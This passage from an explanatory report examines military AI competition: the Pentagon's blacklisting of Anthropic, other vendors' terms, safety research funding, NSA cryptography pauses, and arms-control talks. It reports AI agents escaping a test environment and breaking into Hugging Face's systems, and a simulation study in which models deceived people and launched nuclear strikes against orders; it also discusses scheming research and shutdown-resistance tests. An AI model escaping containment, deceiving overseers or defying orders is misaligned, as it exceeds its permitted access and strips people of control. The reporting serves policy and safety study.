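On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Petitions of this kind usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation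 stands in the meantime. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms barred weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). However, RedState's account of the ruling lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Earlier that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised the Pentagon's threats and suggested that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

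On paper, OpenAI kept those two limits and added a third. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles OpenAI published in July that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for "high-stakes automated decisions". It is puzzling that the Pentagon would accept these limits from OpenAI after banning another company for insisting on two of them.

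The explanation may lie in the wording. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last offer combined a compromise with legal language that would let officials set the safeguards aside "at will". A contract can appear to forbid autonomous weapons but cover only those that break existing law or Pentagon policy. Such a limit adds almost nothing, because the Pentagon writes the policy, and its present policy does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI's three limits, as published, do not specify who decides whether a particular use violates them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic.

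Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism and would have tolerated similar limits from a more agreeable company. OpenAI has been careful to say that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Both explanations could be right, and it would take the full contracts and negotiation records to tell how much each mattered.

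Less is public about Google and xAI. Their models are on GenAI.mil, the portal for which the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, so both companies have presumably accepted it, perhaps with extra language of their own. Musk, who founded xAI, sided with the government and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Some Google and OpenAI employees disagreed with their companies' approach and, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

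Google once took a harder line than Anthropic has. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Ten months later, Google's Gemini model was on the Pentagon's portal.

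OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal rules that limited how it built more powerful models, in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum. It said that parts of the policy had become too rigid for a fast-moving market.

Google's change is the best evidence here that talk of a race between countries can undo a company's safety commitment, because its executives cited the race as a reason. They may have had other reasons, since the Pentagon had also become a much larger potential customer for AI. The old pledge hadn't kept AI out of Maven either. Other contractors took over, and Palantir now builds the system. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Maven during the Google protests, wrote in February that "painting a bullseye on Anthropic" would make headlines but everyone would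 lose in the end.

### Switching suppliers

A buyer with several good suppliers can look for the one with the fewest conditions, and needs only one to give way. Suppose four companies sell similar models and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding to a limit under pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Real companies watch each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower. For example, Altman's support might have helped Anthropic hold out if OpenAI had not been ready to sign the same day.

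Here suppliers are competing for a customer, which can happen without any foreign rival. The competition resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues in that a company that keeps a precaution by itself may lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't, and the precaution then protects nobody. Rivalry with China matters mostly because it gives the buyer a reason to demand fewer conditions and the sellers a respectable reason to agree.

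The Pentagon took much longer to replace Anthropic's software than its contract. In early March it ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Instructions issued that month allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical missions, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban.

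By July the Pentagon had a new target of the end of September for removing Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September, but it is unclear whether the laboratory enforced that deadline. After the appeals court's ruling, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The removal had taken longer than the 180 days first allowed. Contractors were still unsure how widely the ban applied, because the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply it broadly, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted on 19 October.

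The Pentagon's reliance on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage, but that leverage mostly led to delay. Mythos is a stronger case, because the National Security Agency wanted it enough to use it even as the rest of the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat. Trump's June memorandum on national security AI even made room for an exception, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Yet having the best model did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the two limits for anything else, and the terms on which the agency uses Mythos are not public.

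Being indispensable may even have hurt Anthropic's case. The more troops depend on a model, the more alarming it is that its maker might restrict it, and the majority in Washington relied on that fear. A company with a mediocre model could insist on almost any condition, since the Pentagon would simply not buy the model.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its contract was worth at most $200 million, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Hegseth's wider order, which Lin struck down, was much more dangerous to the company because it would have forced every defence contractor to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A start-up that depended on defence contracts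 would probably have given in within days.

Competition between suppliers would do less damage if a law or the Pentagon's own rules held them all to the same limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and Anthropic would lose nothing from such a law. Without shared limits, the next company to refuse a military use will probably have less leverage than Anthropic had, because the White House now wants national security agencies to buy from several vendors. An agency that already uses three models can drop one much faster.

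## How does military competition affect civilian AI safety research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all sold models to defence or intelligence agencies, and they employ many of the people who study how to keep AI safe. Military competition could therefore draw staff and money away from safety research, or lead governments to treat its results as secrets. It could also lead to funding for safety research that has no commercial sponsor.

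### How many people do this work, and who pays them?

Nobody keeps an official count of people working on AI safety. One tally of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 2025 staff worked in technical research and 500 in policy and advocacy. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) puts the number of safety staff at four leading companies at about 373, or 3.4 per cent of their employees. The two counts use very different definitions. The 2025 tally gave OpenAI 25 people working on safety and governance, while Olson's figure was about 200.

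Both counts also miss many university researchers. Two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted nearly 12,000 papers in 2026. A language model that read their titles and abstracts classed 999 of them, or 8.3 per cent, as AI safety papers, compared with 0.3 per cent at the main conferences in 2019. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder.

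Philanthropy funds much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies. The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. The 2026 total is probably too high, because some funders pass money to others and more than half of it is the foundation Coefficient Giving's $1 billion allocation to catastrophic risks in general. It also excludes governments' and AI companies' own spending.

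This sum is about eight times what Congress gave the Pentagon's drone group, DAWG, for 2026, and about a seventh of what the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems that year. The amounts are hard to compare because the Pentagon is buying aircraft, while safety funders mostly pay for salaries and computing. The growth of safety research is better evidence. It sped up while armed forces were spending more on drones, so military spending has not stopped the field from growing, although it might have grown faster without competition for engineers and chips.

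Safety research depends more directly on the financial success of AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood is funded by philanthropy, and that much future philanthropic money will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fell, there would be less money for checking the companies. Pentagon contracts are too small to move the share prices much, but a ban as broad as the one Hegseth tried to impose on Anthropic might.

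### Restrictions on papers, people and services

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how military competition could harm civilian research. Its argument starts from drones and does not depend on AGI. If armies come to rely on weapons that use machine learning to navigate and find targets, governments will treat machine learning as a defence technology and try to keep advances in it from their rivals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI researchers could then face limits on travel and publication, as nuclear scientists have. In a 2025 follow-up, they added that officials who cannot tell which advances matter may restrict too much as a precaution.

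They also think such restrictions would fail to stop the spread of autonomous weapons. The necessary skills and open-source code are already widespread, and a drone doesn't need the best chips. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, uses a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, and the American export limit at the time was 48 times higher. An army may still lack good military data, so the 2024 paper recommends guarding trained weapons models and the data used to train them while leaving general research open.

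This argument is strong for drones but weaker for frontier models, which need large numbers of advanced chips. Hardware controls might slow a rival's work on AGI without much effect on its drones.

There is some evidence for each kind of restriction, but its causes are mixed.

**Movement.** The 2024 paper cites American visa bans on some Chinese researchers. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", though President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That year, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Because such measures apply to people by nationality or field, they also affect safety researchers. They can also backfire. During the early Cold War the United States forced out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist,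 who went on to found China's missile programme.

The evidence for effects on access to AI services is stronger. The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 are one example. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines them more closely than the public knew. VandeHei describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime".

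Companies impose limits too. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first get access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Many safety researchers would support holding back a model that is good at breaking into computers, but this means fewer outsiders can look for its faults.

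Until late 2026, there was little sign that militaries were limiting the publication of AI safety research, and the number of published papers kept rising. Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons, so their not publishing is weak evidence of military limits. The clearest case of government pressure on publishing concerns cryptography.

The 2025 paper also warns that universities may gradually move towards military work through defence funding and shared laboratories. It recommends that universities disclose military funding and let students choose whether to join classified projects. It also raises a legal risk, because a civilian object can become a lawful target under the laws of war if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre or laboratory whose models an army uses.

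### The NSA's request on cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its models' cryptographic discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because engineers were already replacing old algorithms.

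According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do the work, in close coordination with the agency. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

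The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused some work, and The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked for the pauses. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

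It is unclear whether the companies paused their cryptography work. The statement did not announce a pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that it appeared to confirm that tests were continuing. But The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) cites a Reuters report that all three companies had paused, and that Google's work had been nearly at a standstill since November. Both accounts could be right if the companies stopped searching for new attacks but kept measuring what their models could do.

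This was security research, not alignment work. But Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic ability partly to learn what the models can do before release, so a full pause would have stopped one kind of safety testing. Nobody has reported that the NSA asked any company to stop studying whether models have the wrong goals.

The episode still fits the prediction by Simmons-Edler and colleagues surprisingly well. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at important findings, and steps to limit how well commercial models can find weaknesses in codes. These measures would restrict people, publication and AI services, though Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements. The researchers expected autonomous weapons to be the cause, but autonomous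 weapons had nothing to do with the NSA's request. Their 2024 paper deliberately left out cyber warfare. The case supports their general mechanism, in which a civilian discovery gains military value and officials then try to control it.

Whether the US government would also keep alignment research secret depends on what the research is useful for. If a Chinese laboratory copied an American method for keeping AI under control, Americans would be safer too, so the government has less reason to hide it. But some alignment methods also make a model more useful by getting it to follow instructions, and officials might decide to keep those secret.

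The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies expected, although it had a reasonable case for secrecy. An attacker could use a published method before banks and governments had replaced their old systems. The agency also breaks codes, so it might have wanted to keep the weaknesses to itself.

Secrecy still hurts defenders, who have to decide how quickly to act without seeing the evidence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, complained of having to rely on "whisper networks". The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. That is likely if the necessary models are widely available, but if only a few American companies have them, a delay of some months could help a lot.

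### What defence agencies contribute

Defence agencies have also paid for research that makes software safer. In the 2010s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called HACMS to build drone software with mathematical proofs that it was free of certain kinds of flaw. Hackers given access to part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer could not take over its flight controls. DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019, studied images and other inputs designed to fool AI systems, and produced a free tool for testing defences against them. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the teams agreed to make their systems open source.

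Civilian safety researchers work on some of the same problems as the military. Of 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences since 2019, about one in eight concerns robustness against deliberate attempts to fool a model. The methods of DARPA's HACMS program are harder to extend to frontier models, because its engineers could state exactly what the software should do, and nobody can do that for a model's goals. DARPA launched AI Quantified in 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees about AI capabilities, but these would not establish what a model is trying to do. Civilian researchers have also done relatively little on this problem. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, and nine with controlling a model that might be untrustworthy.

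Governments can also help because they know things companies don't. Anthropic's staff cannot easily judge which answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, since much of that knowledge is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has that knowledge and worked with Anthropic on software that blocks worrying conversations, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025). Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers.

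The United States began arranging tests of frontier models in civilian and military agencies at about the same time. In September 2023 the NSA announced an AI security centre to work with industry against threats, chiefly from China and Russia (AP, *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center*, 2023). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the civilian US AI Safety Institute test new models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says such institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff, so military agencies may do more of the testing.

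Security rules can make a race less dangerous. If rivals cannot steal a model, its developer may feel freer to delay release and run more tests. But a rule that admits only people with security clearances shuts out most independent researchers. A sensible compromise would be to guard the model's weights closely while letting vetted outsiders test it on the developer's own computers.

### Do safety findings reach classified systems?

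When a military adopts a company's model, the model's alignment may not hold up in military roles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US national laboratory, conclude in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will reliably limit risks in military settings. They cite a 2025 study of 12 models in simulated crises, in which some models deceived people without being told to, or launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. The study relied on simulations and included models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, but the developers had already trained these models to behave well for ordinary users.

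The versions of models that agencies use on classified networks may also differ from the ones that outsiders test. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others but refused less often when given classified material. Intelligence analysts may need this, but refusal is a behaviour that safety tests are supposed to measure. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Test results for the commercial Claude are therefore only a rough guide to Claude Gov, and Anthropic's announcement did not include separate results.

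Military testers could fill the gap, but the rules are vague about when they should retest a system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Directive 3000.09 does not define which updates are "substantial" enough to require a new review, or specify how often testers should check a model that keeps learning. Repeated adjustment can also hide faults. If engineers train a targeting model on many landscapes but then test and adjust it only in Europe, it may become worse at recognising targets in East Asia, which its original training covered, while its European scores keep improving.

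Independent evaluators have much less access to classified systems than to commercial ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, one researcher from Redwood and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI and took part in a joint investigation whose findings are public. There is no public record of a similar investigation on a classified network. Outsiders would need clearances, and the government could stop them from publishing. Even the developer may not know what went wrong. Anthropic, for example, could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude Gov.

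Secrecy also limits what civilians can learn from the military. If an Air Force officer discovers that a model hides its mistakes, the commercial version may do the same, because the two share most of their training. The Air Force could tell the developer privately, as the AI companies told the NSA about the cryptographic weaknesses. But unless someone publishes at least an unclassified summary, other companies and university researchers won't know to look for the fault in their own models.

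## Can states limit the race or agree on safety rules?

Governments that distrusted each other have limited dangerous weapons before, but they relied heavily on being able to check what the other side had, and it is very hard to check how autonomous a weapon is. Safety warnings are also hard to share. An American officer who finds a dangerous fault in a military model cannot easily warn a university, let alone a Chinese general.

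### Counting missiles and checking software

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, let each country deploy up to 1,550 warheads and inspect the other's forces 18 times a year. Missiles suit this kind of agreement because they take a long time to build and satellites can photograph their silos. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a device that detected neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount.

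Inspectors have no instrument that can show whether a person or a program will choose a drone's targets. The same aircraft can fly with a pilot watching its video or with a program that finds targets itself, and an army could switch between them with a software update on the morning of an attack. A News notes that even after a strike, public information does not always show how far a person was involved. Inspectors could learn more from the source code, but governments are unlikely to hand it over. At the September talks in Geneva, Türkiye stated that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

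Verification does not have to be perfect to work. Suppose a state would gain 5 by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 10 if other countries caught it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. In general the threshold is G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L the loss. Inspectors counting missiles can push the chance of detection above that threshold. For software the chance may be close to zero, so an agreement will hold only if states see almost nothing to gain by breaking it. But autonomy is very useful to an army whose radio links the enemy is jamming. A government that expects its rival to cheat also has a reason to cheat, even if it would prefer that both kept the rules.

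Attack records might help a little with verification. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed that armed forces store the video and the operator's command for every attack and hand over only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the record. If another state later accused an army of letting a machine choose a target, the army could produce the record, and anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The army would not have to reveal its software, but it could leave some attacks out of the records.

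Frontier models pose a different problem. Fujimoto and Benz repeat an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, it needs little physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The infrastructure point fits frontier models poorly, because inspectors could count the chips in the data centres that train them. That count would show roughly how large a model a country could train, but not whether the model was safe. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence of safety that all experts would accept.

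Governments may not want an agreement even when they can count each other's weapons. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The Geneva conference

In September, government experts agreed on a draft text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but the text left open whether it would become law. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva on 16 November to decide. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. The conference stalled on its first morning, when Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

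Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The verb matters because negotiations would have pointed towards a treaty, while governments can "elaborate" a non-binding document. The experts may recommend turning their work into a binding protocol, A News reported, but any one country can block that too.

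A majority of the parties wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The two governments argue that existing law is enough. They have a point, because the laws of war already cover every weapon, and a commander who knowingly sends an autonomous drone into a crowd of civilians commits a crime even without a new treaty. A badly drafted rule might also forbid weapons that would hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. If only some states obeyed the rule, they would be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. But both governments are building these weapons, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

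Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law does not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, so each government sets its own standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, and so may be unable to make the judgements about civilians that the law already requires. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. This proposal is narrower than the slogan "ban killer robots" suggests, since a gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal and the radar-hunting Harpy might too, with limits.

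In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times. The majority could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty without these countries, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the Convention had failed to produce a ban. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still stigmatize the weapons, but it would bind the countries least involved in the race, and some of those might leave once they felt threatened.

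### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons. All five states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have done so, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that a person would stay in the loop for "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had signed up to similar wording in 2022. But a joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024 referred only to "human control over the decision". Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, had the job of informing those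 who would decide whether to launch. The American wording would keep a person in that job, while the Biden–Xi wording would allow software to do it, which could leave a leader with only a few minutes to make a decision based on a false alarm.

Nobody can verify promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but most leaders have little to gain by breaking them, since few would want to give up the launch decision. A state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders has more to gain, and that fear is why the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

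Diplomats have made little progress turning the promises into rules. As of July the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle, which the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls "woefully insufficient" on its own. The Nonproliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference did not address AI in nuclear weapons. On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

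### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. It is unclear which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). For example, the White House might or might not have had to tell Beijing that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

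Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would be a modest form of shared safety research that the two governments could do without counting anything.

Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Taken literally, it would rule out weapons that both countries may want, including interceptors that have to fire within seconds, and contradict the targeting doctrine that the US Joint Staff revised in April. Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly,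 as meaning that AI should not independently authorise major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces the danger of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and see such measures as a useful alternative. There are several models from the Cold War. For example, after 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Two countries could similarly announce large tests of drone swarms, so that radar crews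 would not mistake a swarm for an attack. They could also agree to keep autonomous aircraft away from each other's nuclear bases. Neither step would require them to reveal any software.

Advance notice and hotlines can fail for simple reasons. In 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated before the alarm passed. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. These measures offer no protection against a government that deliberately takes risks to get ahead, but they protect against mistakes by people who want to avoid a war. Many of the dangers of autonomous weapons, including escalation between opposing machines, come from such mistakes.

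### Military exemptions and the US defence bill

Even without binding agreements, states can regulate their own use of AI, but laws on civilian AI mostly exclude armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The Council of Europe's AI treaty of the same year also excludes national defence.

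The EU exempts military AI from its AI Act partly because it considers international law a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force, which leaves the problem to the diplomats in Geneva. The exemption ends when a system is used outside the military, so surveillance software written for soldiers falls under the Act if a police force adopts it. The Act also requires developers to assess serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models they sell in Europe. But a version adapted only for military use would probably be exempt, even though changes such as making it less likely to refuse requests might make it riskier than the original.

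In the United States the most detailed proposals are in the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons and military AI to let a person supervise them and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records are what a scheme like Gubrud and Altmann's would need. The bill would also:

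- write the Pentagon's existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not abolish it by memo
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the weapons. The bill relies on the operational test office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and create a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

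None of this is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had already failed to open debate on its own version because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the two chambers do not agree by early January, the bill expires and the next Congress must start again. That might only delay the AI provisions, because the Senate text follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and their party will control both chambers in the next Congress.

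### Would a ban fail?

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments could not ban dangerous AI because they could not verify a ban. He thought they should fund safe AI instead. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists, modelled on those that award American medical research grants, choose projects that both advanced AI and built in safeguards.

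The history of biological weapons supports him on bans. The 1972 convention against them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme. But the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, part of the same Convention as the Geneva talks, has no inspections either, and armies have largely kept to it. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of catching a cheat was low in both cases, but armies had little to gain from blinding soldiers they could already shoot.

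By this reasoning, a general ban on autonomous weapons would fail, but a ban on unpredictable ones might hold, because commanders dislike weapons they cannot predict. The chances of a ban on weapons that hunt people fall somewhere in between. It would be most likely to collapse in a war like the one in Ukraine, where infantry are among the main targets and jamming makes remote control unreliable.

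McGinnis's alternative has held up less well. In 2010 government grants could still steer AI research. Companies now spend far more on frontier models than the Pentagon does, so grants chosen partly to advance AI would do little except speed it up further. Public money would do more good funding work that has no customers, such as detecting deception in models, though it would not restrain a rival who ignored the results.

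### Sharing safety research with a rival

Rendall and his co-authors want the United States to prioritise its own safety work and cooperation with other countries over racing. There is a precedent for helping a rival with safety. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, because their theft or misuse would have threatened Americans too. But that programme began only after the rivalry had ended, and Russia was too poor to refuse.

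Sharing is also not always safe. It could tempt hesitant states to deploy something that is still dangerous, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, and some alignment methods would make a rival's military AI more useful. Shared tests avoid most of this problem. If American and Chinese engineers used the same test for whether a model resists being switched off, each government would learn what to look for, and neither would get a better weapon. If a model failed, both would have a reason to slow down. The exchange that Bessent described is therefore more promising than its vague wording suggests, provided that the tests cover military versions as well as commercial ones.

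### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

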